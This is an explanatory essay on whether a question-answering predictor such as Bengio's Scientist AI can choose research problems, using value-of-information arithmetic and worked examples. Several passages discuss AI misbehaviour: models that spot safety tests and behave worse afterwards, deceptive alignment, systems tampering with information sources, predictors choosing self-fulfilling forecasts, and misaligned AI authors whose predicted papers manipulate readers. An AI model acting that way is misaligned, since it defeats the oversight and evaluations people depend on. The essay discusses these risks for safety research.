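# Can an AI that only answers questions choose which research to do?

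## What a predictor does and what choosing a research problem involves

Some AI safety researchers want to build a powerful predictor, an AI system that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. It takes in a statement or question and returns a probability. They hope to use it to speed up science, including research on making AI safe. But research starts with choosing a problem, and people disagree about whether a predictor could do that, or even help much with it.

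Suppose a small safety team has money for one year and a predictor it has good reason to trust. The team worries about AI models that can tell a safety test from ordinary use, since such a model might behave well in the test and badly afterwards. The team can give the predictor any statement and get back a probability that it is true. One such statement is "A classifier that reads the model's internal activations will flag at least 90% of the prompts the model treats as tests." But the team also has to choose what to work on that year, and it is not obvious which statement it should give the predictor to help it choose.

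### Predictors, agents and scaffolds

No such predictor exists yet at the scale the team would need. The best-known attempt to design one is the Scientist AI, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and the founder of the research organisation LawZero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general plan, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the predictor at its core more formally. LawZero had raised about $35 million when Bengio spoke to the podcast host Robert Wiblin in April 2026, and a version on the scale of today's leading models would cost billions.

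The design treats each statement about the world as a variable that is either true or false. The 2026 paper gives the example "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". A query is a pair (x, y), where y is the statement in question and x is the context to assume. The predictor returns a number Q(y | x) between 0 and 1, which should be close to the Bayesian posterior P₀(y | x, D). This posterior is the probability an ideal reasoner would assign to y after starting with a broad prior P₀ and updating on x and a fixed dataset D. For the safety team, x might describe the model and the classifier, and y might be the claim that the classifier reaches 90%.

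The dataset distinguishes what someone wrote from what is true. If a blog post claims that such classifiers work, the dataset records that its author made the claim, and whether they work remains a separate variable with its own probability. The team can therefore ask separately whether experts would call a direction promising and whether it will produce the result.

The predictor has no memory between queries, so the same query always gets the same answer. A research project involves many decisions that depend on earlier results, so someone has to add each new result to the context of the next query. Training also never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. If the team follows a forecast and the project succeeds, that success can enter the dataset for a later training run as an ordinary observation, but it does not change the current predictor. Bengio and colleagues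 want this for safety, because a system with a stake in outcomes might bias its answers to bring them about. The predictor is therefore never rewarded for pointing researchers to a good problem, and part of the dispute is whether it would need such a reward.

An agent, by contrast, picks actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal. In August 2026 Anthropic described agents working as automated alignment researchers. Anthropic set the task, which was to find ways of further training a model to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but the agents chose the methods. Their best method outperformed ideas from experienced human researchers.

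A scaffold is ordinary program code that calls a predictor repeatedly and decides what to do with the answers. A very simple scaffold would run the same query on fifty project descriptions and sort them by the number returned. A more ambitious one would choose an action based on the answers, observe what happened, add the observation to the next query and repeat. The whole system is then an agent, even though the predictor inside it is the same as before. Bengio and colleagues warned about this conversion in 2025. By the time of the interview with Wiblin, Bengio was also working on doing it deliberately, by asking the predictor how probable it is that a given action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. The 2026 paper puts any agency the system needs, "e.g., for creative thought", into scaffold code that people can inspect, but its safety proof does not cover agentic scaffolds.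 Whether a predictor can choose research therefore depends a good deal on how much scaffolding one allows it.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues foresaw three uses for the design: a tool for scientists in general, a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions by other AI systems, and a research tool for building smarter AI more safely. They want the research tool to help determine whether anyone can design a superintelligent agent that is assuredly safe, and if so how. They would rather not ask an agent, because it might propose code containing back doors that people fail to spot. In the research cycle they sketch, the system assigns probabilities to several competing theories and proposes experiments likely to tell them apart, and humans run the experiments. The cycle begins with data that somebody has already collected on a topic, and it does not cover how the team came to study that topic.

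### The parts of picking a problem

Researchers call skill at such choices research taste. The *Research Taste* page on the forum LessWrong defines it as "the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides it into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and separates these from implementation, which means coding, debugging and running experiments. The paper's benchmark gives a model a fixed research problem. The model describes experiments in words, a second AI system (the same one in every run) codes and runs them, and the model reads the results and decides what to try next. This set-up isolates experimental design and interpretation well but leaves out problem selection, so the safety team would learn little from a high score about whether the model could have found the problem itself.

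Choosing a research problem involves three tasks. Origination is coming up with a research direction (a problem together with a rough way of attacking it) that is not yet on the list of candidates. Ranking is ordering the directions already on that list. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists "coming up with and prioritizing research ideas" as a single stage of AI research, but a system might do well at either half and badly at the other. Someone also has to decide what the results are supposed to be good for, because without that there is no standard for calling one direction better than another.

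Suppose the safety team's list has two projects. One is the classifier that reads the model's activations. The other is a set of tests built from records of real use, so that the model gets no cue that it is being tested. A predictor could help the team rank the two by estimating how likely each is to hit its target within the year.

Then someone on the team says that nobody has looked at when the ability to spot tests appears during training, and suggests running the same tests on copies of the model saved at successive stages. Her suggestion is origination, because no query had mentioned the idea before she spoke, and the predictor's answers about the other two projects could have been perfect without including it.

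The predictor might give the classifier a 70% chance of working, the saved-copies study 60% and the realistic tests 40%. The best choice would still depend on the team's aim. If the team has to advise in nine months on whether a company should release a particular model, the realistic tests may be the best choice, because they would give direct evidence of how that model behaves in use. If the team wants to know whether behavioural tests could ever certify much more capable systems, the saved-copies study is probably the best choice.

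A query also has to include the aim to make sense. Bengio and colleagues say that "Red is the best color" is not a valid statement, because it expresses a preference rather than a property of the world. "This is the best research direction" seems to have the same problem. The team could fix it by specifying whose preference it is ("most senior researchers would choose this direction") or by naming an effect ("finishing this project will change the release decision"). The predictor can handle either version, but a person or a piece of code has to decide which one the team cares about.

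The plain description of the worry also has to be made precise. A model might count as recognising a test when its written reasoning mentions one, when a classifier finds the recognition in its activations, or when its behaviour shifts, and each definition leads to a different project. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, calls making a concern precise "formalization" and thinks it is where most of the research agendas he works with get stuck. One of his examples is "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. Formalizing it means defining it precisely enough to write an evaluation and be confident that the evaluation tests the right thing. In the terms above, formalization is partly origination and partly aim-setting, because judging whether a definition captures the concern requires knowing what the concern was.

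### Three views of who should choose

The most optimistic view is that a team can choose its research by asking a predictor how valuable each direction is, for instance by asking how much the result would improve the team's later decisions. Bengio and colleagues come closest to this view when they argue that scientific discovery doesn't need reinforcement learning agents, because probabilistic predictions can be turned into experimental designs.

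Others hold that people must keep choosing research problems, because forecasts help them compare options but do not turn a vague concern into a question or show which answers would matter. Africa defends a near-term version of this view, expecting AI to help brainstorm formalizations but not to replace human judgement about them within 18 months of March 2026.

The remaining view is that only an agent that does research chooses research problems well, because the skill comes from acting, seeing what happens and choosing again. The writer Gwern Branwen makes the general case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The LessWrong post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* uses it to criticize the Scientist AI, arguing that actively seeking out information is usually the best way to do science.

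Much of this disagreement comes down to four questions of fact.

One question is whether anyone can forecast the outcome of a research direction before the work begins. Honesty and good calibration do not guarantee this. If one direction in ten works and nothing known beforehand shows which, even the best possible predictor will give each direction a 10% chance, and the team will have no way to rank them. The hopeful view depends on outcomes being at least somewhat predictable from what people have already written down. Human choosers depend on this too, though an agent that can try many things with little effort depends on it less.

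The views also differ on whether AI systems can generate proposals good enough to belong on the list. If they cannot, a predictor can pick nothing better than the best proposal people give it. The 2026 design includes a component, the Explainer, that proposes statements relevant to a query, but only to improve the answer to a question someone has already asked. Good proposals from a scaffold built around a predictor would remove much of the case for keeping people in charge of coming up with proposals, but would not by themselves show who should set the aim.

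Choosing a research problem also involves judging its importance. A forecast that the classifier will reach 90% comes out right or wrong within the year, so the team can check the predictor's record on similar forecasts. But the team may not learn for a decade whether it was important to know when models learn to spot tests, or the answer may depend on which AI systems people go on to build. It is unclear whether people or models can tell important directions from unimportant ones without outcomes to correct them. If experienced researchers can and models cannot, people have to keep making that judgment. But researchers may mostly be unable to do it either. Their agreement with one another would then be weak evidence of skill, and a model that learned to match their judgments would have learned very little about which directions are important.

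The last question is whether choosing research problems well requires doing research. A researcher who has watched forty classifiers fail may be good at judging the forty-first. A predictor can learn what she knows from her notes if it can be written down. But if she learned it by choosing each trial based on the one before, and from small things she never thought to record, a system trained on a fixed dataset of other people's records will lack it, and the advocates of agents are right about at least this part of research.

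## Asking a predictor for the expected value of a research direction

Researchers who argue about priorities mostly make competing forecasts. One thinks a project will fail, another thinks it will work but nobody will act on the result, and a third thinks it will take two years. The optimistic argument is that once a team agrees on its aim, its members disagree only about what would happen if someone did the work. If so, a system that forecasts these outcomes better than the team should also rank the projects better, because a few lines of code can calculate the ranking from the forecasts.

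Statisticians and decision theorists worked out most of that arithmetic in the 1950s and 1960s. They treated an experiment as something a person can buy before making a decision, and asked how much it is worth.

### The value of a result

Suppose the safety team has to choose an action a, such as adopting a new safety technique or declining it. Let U be the utility of what follows, a number for how good the outcome is. If the team decides now, it takes the action with the highest expected utility. If it does some research first, it sees a result y and then takes the best action given y. The expected value of information is the difference between the two:

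EVI = E over y of [max over a of E(U | a, y)] − max over a of E(U | a)

For an ideal decision-maker this is never negative, because the team can always ignore the result.

*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes three early versions of the idea. Robert Schlaifer (1959) measured the benefit in money, for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk. Howard Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) measured it as a rise in expected utility, which is the formula above. Ronald Howard (1967) used the most that someone should pay to learn the answer. These measures can differ when the decision-maker dislikes risk. For the setting it studies, the paper advises against the expected-utility version when risk attitude is important. Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) had already combined the probabilities with the economic stakes of a decision, and claimed that one could then assign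 a numerical value to reducing any uncertainty.

A second measure leaves decisions out. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, adapted Claude Shannon's theory of communication to experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge about the world. The resulting quantity is the expected information gain. If θ is the thing the team is unsure about and H is its entropy (the usual measure of uncertainty, −Σ p log₂ p), then

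EIG = H(θ) − E over y of [H(θ | y)]

The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Other measures exist, and *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) notes that statisticians do not fully agree on what counts as a valid one.

A small example shows how far the two can differ. Suppose the technique works with probability 0.6. Adopting it is worth 10 if it works and −20 if it does not, and declining is worth 0. With no further evidence, adopting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, so the team should decline.

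Now the team can first run a test that comes back positive 90% of the time if the technique works and 20% of the time if it doesn't.

- A positive result has probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. It raises the probability that the technique works to 0.54 / 0.62, or about 0.87. Adopting then pays 6.13 on average, so the team adopts.
- A negative result has probability 0.38 and lowers the probability that the technique works to about 0.16. Adopting would pay about −15.3, so the team declines and gets 0.

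The average payoff is 0.62 × 6.13 = 3.8 with the test and 0 without it, so the test is worth 3.8, which is the most a risk-neutral team should pay for it. A perfect test would be worth 6. The team starts with 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the technique and ends with an average of 0.58, so the expected information gain is about 0.39 bits.

Learning how a fair coin landed in another building would give the team a full bit of information, over twice as much as the test does. But the team will decline the technique whether the coin landed heads or tails, so the answer is worth 0. The management scientist Andrew Vazsonyi made the same point in 1979 with a different example, which *Information Systems in Management Science* describes as a counterexample to the common notion that information is worth more the more uncertainty it removes.

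The value of the test also changes if the payoffs change while every probability stays the same. Here is what happens when only the loss from adopting a technique that fails varies:

| Loss from adopting a failure | Best action without the test | Value of the test | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopt | 0 | 0.39 bits |
| 5 | Adopt | 1.0 | 0.39 bits |
| 20 | Decline | 3.8 | 0.39 bits |
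| 100 | Decline | 0 | 0.39 bits |

When the loss is 1, the team should adopt even after a negative result, and when it is 100, the team should decline even after a positive one, so the test is worthless in both cases. A perfect predictor could supply all the probabilities and still be unable to tell which row the team is in, so the payoffs have to come from outside the predictor.

Bengio and colleagues also leave a value judgement to people in their safety argument. The guardrail that screens the predictor's answers needs a definition of the harmful event it should prevent. They call choosing this definition a normative decision that people should make, and they do not try to settle whether designers would get it right.

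### How the Scientist AI would pick experiments

In the 2025 version of the design, the Scientist AI scores experiments by their expected information gain about which theory explains the data. There are too many possible experiments to list and score, so Bengio and colleagues propose using GFlowNets to train a generator that produces promising ones. GFlowNets are a method for training a neural network to sample higher-scoring objects more often.

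Calculating the score directly would take many combinations of theories and outcomes each time, so a second network learns to estimate it from made-up cases. For each case, the current generator suggests an experiment, and the system samples a relevant theory from its posterior, so that more probable theories come up more often. The system then samples an outcome, assuming that the theory is correct and the experiment is run. The second network's training target is the logarithm of the ratio of the outcome's probability under that theory to its probability averaged over all the theories.

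The average of these logarithms is the expected information gain. In the example above, a working technique that tests positive contributes log₂(0.9 / 0.62), or 0.54 bits. A failing technique that tests positive contributes log₂(0.2 / 0.62), or −1.63 bits, because the positive result lowers the probability assigned to failure. Weighting all four combinations by how often they occur gives 0.39 bits again.

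This procedure has the weakness shown in the coin example. If the theories included claims about the coin's position, looking at the coin would score higher than testing the technique. The score is therefore useful only if someone has already limited the theories to ones worth telling apart.

The procedure would not be hard to adapt, though. For each sampled outcome, a scaffold could ask the predictor how likely the technique now is to work, find the best action, and record its expected payoff in place of the logarithm. This would estimate the first term of the EVI formula and require only two extra inputs, a list of actions and their payoffs. This adaptation is probably the best reason to think the design could rank research by value, although Bengio and colleagues do not develop it that way.

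A system that looks for informative experiments might also find ways to cheat. Suppose the team wants to know how often a model recognises safety tests. Retraining the model until it never recognises one would remove all uncertainty about the number, but the team would learn nothing about the model it was worried about. Bengio and colleagues warn of plans that tamper with the source of the information in this way. They propose excluding tampering from the scope of the experiment and treating the AI's own computations as outside the hypothetical world in which the experiment takes place, so that no plan can involve altering its code. They would also use the Scientist AI as a guardrail to filter out dangerous or unethical experiments.

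Scoring by value creates another way for this to happen. A project scores well if its result is likely to change a decision, and an alarming report can change a decision. The team would want to rule that out too.

### Turning a direction into queries

An experiment has a list of possible outcomes with probabilities attached. A research direction usually doesn't, so the team has to break it into questions that the predictor can answer. The formula suggests how to do this. Let a₀ be the action the team would take if it did no research. Averaging the payoff of a₀ over all possible results gives back its ordinary expected payoff, so the formula can be written as

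EVI = E over y of [max over a of E(U | a, y) − E(U | a₀, y)]

The part in brackets is zero whenever a₀ is still the best action after the result, so the value of the research is the probability that the result changes the decision times the average gain when it does. In the worked example, the team switches from declining to adopting after 62% of results, with an average gain of 6.13.

Research directions also fail to produce clear results, and they cost money. If unclear results change nothing, this gives

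net value = P(clear result) × P(decision changes | clear result) × average gain when it changes − cost

Suppose the safety team with the three projects aims to advise on the release of a particular model in nine months. The probabilities below are examples of what a predictor might return. The team itself set the value of correcting a wrong release decision at 50 units.

| Direction | Clear result in time | Decision changes, given a clear result | Gain | Cost | Net value |
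|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on activations | 0.90 | 0.10 | 50 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Tests built from real use | 0.60 | 0.40 | 50 | 4 | 8.0 |
| Study of saved copies | 0.80 | 0.05 | 50 | 3 | −1.0 |

A project can produce a clear result without succeeding. The classifier project might have a 70% chance of reaching its target and a 90% chance of showing clearly whether the target can be reached. A clear failure is useful if the company was planning to rely on the classifier.

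The table also shows which forecasts deserve more scrutiny. The tests built from real use rank above the classifier unless their chance of changing the decision drops from 40% to below about 22%, so the 40% estimate is the one to check if the team doubts any of the numbers.

The second query has to assume the outcome of the first, which is easy to do by adding "the project produced a clear result" to the context. Otherwise, multiplying the two probabilities could overstate the value, because clear results may also be the ones that would have surprised nobody.

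Gains and costs are quantities, but the predictor only gives probabilities of true-or-false statements. A scaffold can calculate expected quantities from these probabilities by asking about thresholds. If a project takes a whole number of months, its expected length is the sum of the probabilities that it takes more than 0 months, more than 1 month, more than 2 months and so on. The same method works for money or the number of users affected.

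The Explainer in the 2026 design can generate intermediate statements ("the company's safety board will ask for a second evaluation"), so the team doesn't have to think of every way a result might affect the decision. The predictor then averages over several sets of these statements. Bengio and colleagues compare this with a mathematician who becomes more confident in a conjecture after seeing a sketch of a proof.

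The formula assumes that people use results well, and often they don't. A company may see a damning result and release the model anyway, or misread an ambiguous one and delay a safe model. The team should ask what the company would do with each result, and count it as a loss when a result leads to a worse decision. A project can then have negative net value even if it costs nothing. The formula also covers only one result followed by one decision, so it undervalues a project whose main benefit is showing what to try next.

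*Information Systems in Management Science* calls applying the definition to real situations "extremely difficult, if not impossible". That comment was about business decisions made without a powerful predictor. A predictor would make the probabilities easier to get, but it would help less with the other part of the problem, writing down the actions and payoffs.

### Forecasting work that someone makes happen

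The first query can bias the ranking if it is worded in the obvious way: "Given that a team pursues this direction, will it produce a clear result?" The directions that teams pursue differ from the ones they leave alone, partly because promising or fashionable directions attract stronger teams.

Suppose a direction works 50% of the time for a strong team and 10% of the time for an average team, and strong teams run 80% of the projects of this kind that go ahead. The correct answer to the query is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%. But if a funder commissions the work from a team picked at random, and only one team in five is strong, the probability of success is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 18%. Both numbers are accurate, but only the second helps the funder. If strong teams ignored another direction with the same prospects, the first kind of query would rank it lower, even though the funder's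 chance of success would be the same.

The query should instead be about what would happen if someone intervened from outside to make the team do the work. Causal modelling writes this kind of intervention as do(…). Given an ordinary condition, the predictor can reason backwards from the team's decision to its likely causes. For example, if the safety team pursues the classifier next year, its pilot study this summer probably went well, so the classifier will probably work. With do(the team pursues the classifier), the predictor can't treat the decision as evidence about the pilot study and has to work out only the decision's effects.

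Bengio and colleagues set a rule that adding an intervention to the context may change the predictor's estimates about the future but not about the past. They apply the rule to the release of the predictor's own answers, and suggest teaching it during training with statements in do notation, generated from pieces of causal models. A team ranking research would need the predictor to handle interventions on projects as well as it handles the release of its answers. The mathematics is also unfinished, because expressions with do fall outside the formal language the paper defines for queries. Bengio and colleagues leave fixing this to later work.

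A predictor asked the interventional question can still use evidence from other researchers' choices. If three strong groups have already started on a direction, the dataset may contain their announcements, and the predictor can count their interest as a sign of promise. The intervention only prevents it from inferring extra promise from the choice that the query imposes.

The records mostly describe projects that somebody wanted to do, so the predictor still has to infer how the others would have gone. If strong teams always avoid some type of problem, the records contain no direct evidence of how they would do on it, and an honest predictor should return a less certain forecast. It would help if a funder gave out some grants by lottery. It also helps to include the actual team, budget and starting date in the query. If the safety team in the example above knows that it is average, its own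 figure is 10%.

### Forecasts that change what gets funded

A published forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a funder supports any research direction to which the predictor gives at least a 50% chance of success, and one direction has a 60% chance with funding and a 5% chance without it. If the predictor publishes 60%, the funder supports the direction and the forecast is correct, but 5% would also be correct if published, because the funder would then not support it. An accurate predictor could therefore give either answer, and its answer would determine whether the direction gets funded.

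In 2025 Bengio and colleagues named this as a way in which even a pure predictor might influence the world, since it would in effect get to choose which prophecy to fulfil. The 2026 paper deals with it in the scaffold, which decides what to release. Write Q̃(y | x) for the released answer. A released value q is self-consistent if

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

This means the predictor still gives q as the probability when it is told that the scaffold is about to release q. In the example, both 0.60 and 0.05 satisfy the equation.

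Sometimes no forecast matches the true chance of success that results from releasing it. For example, a contrarian funder might fund only directions rated below 50%, on the theory that others will fund the rest. Suppose a direction has a 60% chance of success with this funding and a 5% chance without it. Any forecast below 50% then raises the true chance to 60%, while any forecast of 50% or more leaves it at 5%. The scaffold may instead release the forecast that comes closest to the resulting true chance. Here that is just under 50%, which gets the direction funded and is too low by a little over 10 percentage points.

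When several answers are self-consistent, Bengio and colleagues want the scaffold to choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. Their examples include calibration, fit to the training data and a lower predicted probability of harm. Of these, only the last bears on whether a research direction deserves money. But for the funder, choosing between 60% and 5% is the same as deciding whether to fund the work. Somebody would have to write a criterion for that choice into the scaffold, which would again require a view of what the research is worth.

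The 2025 paper offers a different remedy, a counterfactual query. The team asks what the probability would be if the answer had no effect on the world, for example because someone deleted it immediately. This removes the circularity, so there is only one correct answer.

Deleting the forecast can still give an unhelpful number on its own. Suppose the direction has a 10% chance of finding money elsewhere if nobody sees the forecast. The counterfactual answer is then 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05, or about 10%, which is low mainly because the work will probably never happen. The funder needs a query that combines the deleted forecast with do(the funder pays for this direction). The answer is then 60%, however the funder reacts to forecasts.

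A gap remains because people do read the answer. A team that learns it has a 60% chance of success may work harder or relax, and rivals may join in or stay away. These effects are probably small compared with the effect of funding, but they could be large for a forecast that the whole field follows. Bengio and colleagues also note that if the assumption in a query contradicts the training data outright, the probability is undefined and any answer would appear valid. They suggest having a second copy of the system assess whether releasing the first copy's answer would do harm, without letting the second copy change that answer.

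### Picking the top of a long list

Even with the right queries, the research direction with the highest estimate in a long list tends to be worth less than its estimate. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Each estimate is the true value plus some error, and the highest estimate is likely to have an error that inflates it.

Suppose the true values of fifty research directions vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 5, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 10. If both are normally distributed, the highest of the fifty estimates will average about 35, but the direction with that estimate will be worth only about 15 on average. A team that chooses it will still do better on average than by picking at random, but if it trusts the estimate, it will have expected more than twice the value it gets.

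The solution is to combine each direction's noisy estimate with what directions of this kind are usually worth. In this example, the resulting posterior mean is four-fifths of the way from the noisy estimate to 10, so an estimate of 35 becomes 15.

If all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinking them leaves their order unchanged and only corrects the expectations. If some are noisier than others, it can change which direction ranks first. Suppose one direction has an estimate of 30 with the same large error as before, and another has an estimate of 20 with an error of only 2.5. The first shrinks to 14 and the second to 18, so the team should choose the second.

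In theory a Scientist AI would do this automatically, because its target is a Bayesian posterior. Let mᵢ be the expected value of direction i given all the evidence D, and suppose the team picks the direction with the highest mᵢ. Since the choice depends only on D, learning which direction the team picked adds no evidence, and the winner's expected value is still its own mᵢ. The top estimate is therefore no more inflated than the others, however many directions the team compares.

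The argument holds only if all the estimates use the same evidence. If each query contains only one project's description, the predictor can't use information in the other forty-nine descriptions, which might show, for example, that ten groups are about to publish the same result. Including all fifty descriptions in every query would fix this.

It also needs the predictor to match the posterior exactly, while a real one only approximates it. The approximation errors act like the noise in the example, and choosing the top estimate selects for them. Bengio and colleagues argue that, with enough computation, cases where the predictor is confident and the ideal posterior is not become vanishingly rare. But that claim is about the share of queries, and a longer list is more likely to include a rare error. If one direction in a thousand gets a wildly inflated estimate, a list of fifty has about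 a 5% chance of containing one. A list of five thousand has a 99% chance, and the inflated estimate will probably rank first.

Repeating the query won't expose the error, because the same query always gets the same answer, but rewording it might. For guardrails, the 2025 paper suggests putting confidence intervals around the predicted probabilities and applying a stricter threshold where the interval is wide. A ranking scaffold could similarly shrink the estimates more where the predictor is less certain. How much shrinkage current models need depends on how accurately they forecast research. The team could estimate this by having the predictor rank past projects whose results it has not seen, then checking whether its top-ranked projects did as well as it predicted.

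## Getting new research directions out of a predictor

Someone has to come up with fifty research directions before anyone can rank them. A colleague on the safety team thought of the study of saved copies, and it is not obvious that a predictor could have.

One argument that a predictor can originate research directions begins with the fact that a direction is text, and a simple program can produce text. A program that strung words together at random would eventually write the colleague's suggestion, and a good enough predictor would then rate it highly. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰ different fifty-word descriptions, so nobody could wait for the right one. On this view, originating a direction is a search problem, and the team needs a way to reach the good descriptions early. Bengio and colleagues similarly wrote in 2025 that generating hypotheses and designing experiments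 to test them does not require human-like agency.

There are at least four ways to run the search.

### Generating candidates and scoring them

The simplest method is to add a generator, such as an ordinary language model, that writes several thousand candidate directions. A scaffold queries the predictor about the likely results of each one, discards duplicates and gives the team the highest-scoring candidates.

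The generator can be useful even if most of its candidates are bad. Suppose one in 1,000 deserves a place on the team's list, so 5,000 candidates include about five good ones. If filtering by score keeps 90% of the good candidates and 1% of the rest, the scaffold returns four or five good directions and about fifty bad ones. The team can read all of them in an afternoon. Without the predictor, it would have to read about a thousand descriptions to find each good one.

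If the predictor wrongly gives high scores to 10% of the bad candidates, the same four or five good directions are mixed in with about 500 bad ones. The method therefore depends heavily on how accurately the predictor scores bad proposals. It also fails if the generator never writes a good proposal, however accurate the predictor is.

### Finding the open question that matters most

A more focused method starts from the team's aim. The team writes down a statement it wants to check, then looks for the unanswered question whose answer would give it the most information about whether that statement is true.

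The predictor can't respond to "Which question should we study?", because that isn't true or false. The scaffold has to work out the answer from several queries. Let A be the statement "This model will behave in use as it did in our tests", which the predictor considers 60% likely. For each candidate statement z, the scaffold asks how likely z is, how likely A is if z is true, and how likely A is if z is false. Two candidates might come out like this:

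| Candidate statement z | P(z) | P(A) if z is true | P(A) if z is false | Expected information gain about A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model learned to spot tests only in the last stage of training | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.12 bits |
| An earlier model from the same company behaved much worse in use than in tests | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.07 bits |

Bad news about the earlier model would move the estimate furthest, from 60% to 15%, but it is unlikely. The question about training stages has the higher expected gain, and testing the saved copies is the way to answer it. The calculation now leads to the colleague's suggestion, provided the generator writes down the statement about training stages.

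These figures assume that the team would learn for certain whether z is true, but a real study usually gives weaker evidence. If the team is trying to make a decision, the scaffold can use the expected value of information instead of bits.

The same method could serve other aims. *AI systems with research taste* (2025), a short note, proposes a system that picks questions with checkable answers by how useful they would be for training an AI model, much as a teacher picks the right question for a student. Its author suspects that the skill of picking such questions may be much harder to build than the skill of solving problems.

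### Predicting a paper that nobody has written

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposed having a language model predict what human researchers would write. The paper treats the model as a predictor of observations. Given that some text has appeared in the world, the model predicts what other text would appear with it, and supplying the first text is called conditioning. For example, a team could give the model the web address of the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, with a date in 2050, and have it fill in the page. To fill it in well, the model has to predict what researchers would probably have discovered by then.

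A predictor that only returns probabilities can also be used to produce such a page, using a method Bengio and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper. The scaffold asks how likely the page is to start with a given word, picks a first word at random according to the probabilities, and does the same for each following word. Each query can halve the set of possible words, so the scaffold needs only 16 queries to choose one word from 65,536, and 192 to write a twelve-word title.

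The wording of the condition makes a large difference. Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". It produced an article explaining that there is no single solution. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the title (ARC is an alignment research group), the model produced a report presented as a full solution. They could not tell whether this was the best solution the model could produce.

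The method doesn't need to work as well for choosing research as it does for solving alignment. The introduction to a predicted paper states a problem and a rough approach to it, which is all the team needs. If the predicted results are wrong, the team can ignore them and do the study itself.

The team could also condition the model on a review article from 2031 that traces a successful line of work back to one early study, and have the model write the paragraph describing that study. This works because later events are evidence about earlier ones. Hubinger and colleagues give the example that if someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was probably there yesterday. To make the model less likely to write fiction or a joke, they suggest adding more observations, such as signed endorsements from alignment researchers.

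Hubinger and colleagues worry mainly that the model may predict text by an AI author. An exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by people in 1990, but by a machine in 2022. Similarly, the more impressive the paper the team asks for, the more likely an AI system is to have written it. If that system is misaligned, its predicted paper might manipulate readers, even though the model making the prediction has no such aim. Hubinger and colleagues therefore try to make AI authors unlikely, for example by conditioning on a disaster that destroys chip factories and slows AI development.

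This has become harder since 2023. By August 2026, Anthropic's research agents had outperformed ideas from experienced human researchers, so current training records contain good evidence that future alignment papers will have AI authors.

A Scientist AI might handle this better. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a team can only condition on observations, such as a page that names a human author. A Scientist AI also accepts facts as context, so the team could add "No AI system contributed to this paper". This helps only if the predictor interprets the statement as the team intends.

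### Asking what to ask

If the team doesn't know which of these queries to use, it could, for instance, ask for a forecast of which ones a group of experienced researchers would choose after working with the predictor for a year.

Hubinger and colleagues had mixed feelings about doing this for their own problem of how to condition a model safely. They think it is probably a better starting point than asking for a full solution to alignment, because people are more likely to make progress on conditioning, and so a good answer is more likely to have a human author. But the team would still need a reason to think that the answer was a prediction of human work and not of an AI's.

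They also warn that the predicted researchers might conclude that they know of no safe method. A laboratory that had relied on the model to provide one would then have wasted its lead over less careful competitors. People should therefore estimate in advance whether the model will find an answer, which they can only do by working on the problem themselves. That work also makes the model more likely to predict that humans will succeed.

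The questions people would ask may also not suit the predictor. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this for models that solve problems by splitting them into parts. People choose parts that are easy for people, but different parts may be easy for a model. The 2026 Scientist AI instead includes a component trained to find the questions that help the predictor itself.

### What the Scientist AI supplies

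This component is the Explainer, which proposes statements relevant to a query for the Predictor to rate. It can also propose a structure showing how the statements depend on one another. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, because the Predictor can't average over every statement that might be relevant.

Suppose the query is whether the model will behave in use as it did in tests. The Explainer might propose "The model learned to spot tests only in the last stage of training". If the Predictor puts this at 50%, and the final answer depends heavily on whether it is true, it is an open question worth studying, and the scaffold can save it for the team. Ordinary forecasting would then produce research questions as a by-product, which is probably the best argument that this design can come up with new research directions.

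When a query involves somebody's claim, the paper requires the Explainer to include the statement that the claim is true, so the Predictor has to assign a probability to the claim itself. A scaffold could use this to go through the literature and list widely repeated claims that the Predictor still rates close to 50%.

The scaffold can also run the Explainer on its own earlier proposals, search databases or run simulations. Bengio and colleagues allow such tools if they reduce the error on the current query and their results reach the Predictor only as context. The Predictor must never learn to use them to steer the world. They place the agency for "creative thought" in this loop of queries and tool use, although critics would already call the loop an agent.

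The paper specifies what the Explainer and the Predictor each have to do, but it does not describe a scaffold for creative work, and it leaves the design of agents with tools for later. It gives requirements but no finished algorithm for turning raw documents into observations and attributed claims. None of its examples of audited criteria for the scaffold measures whether a research direction is new or worth pursuing, so the team would have to write that criterion.

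Putting creativity in auditable code also achieves less than it seems to, because the new ideas come from the Explainer's trained network, which nobody can read the way they read code. People can easily check a loop that calls the Explainer 5,000 times and keeps the fifty best proposals, but not how the Explainer came up with them. Even if the probabilities for those fifty are honest, the team may not notice that the Explainer never proposes a certain kind of safety study.

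### Concepts that have no name yet

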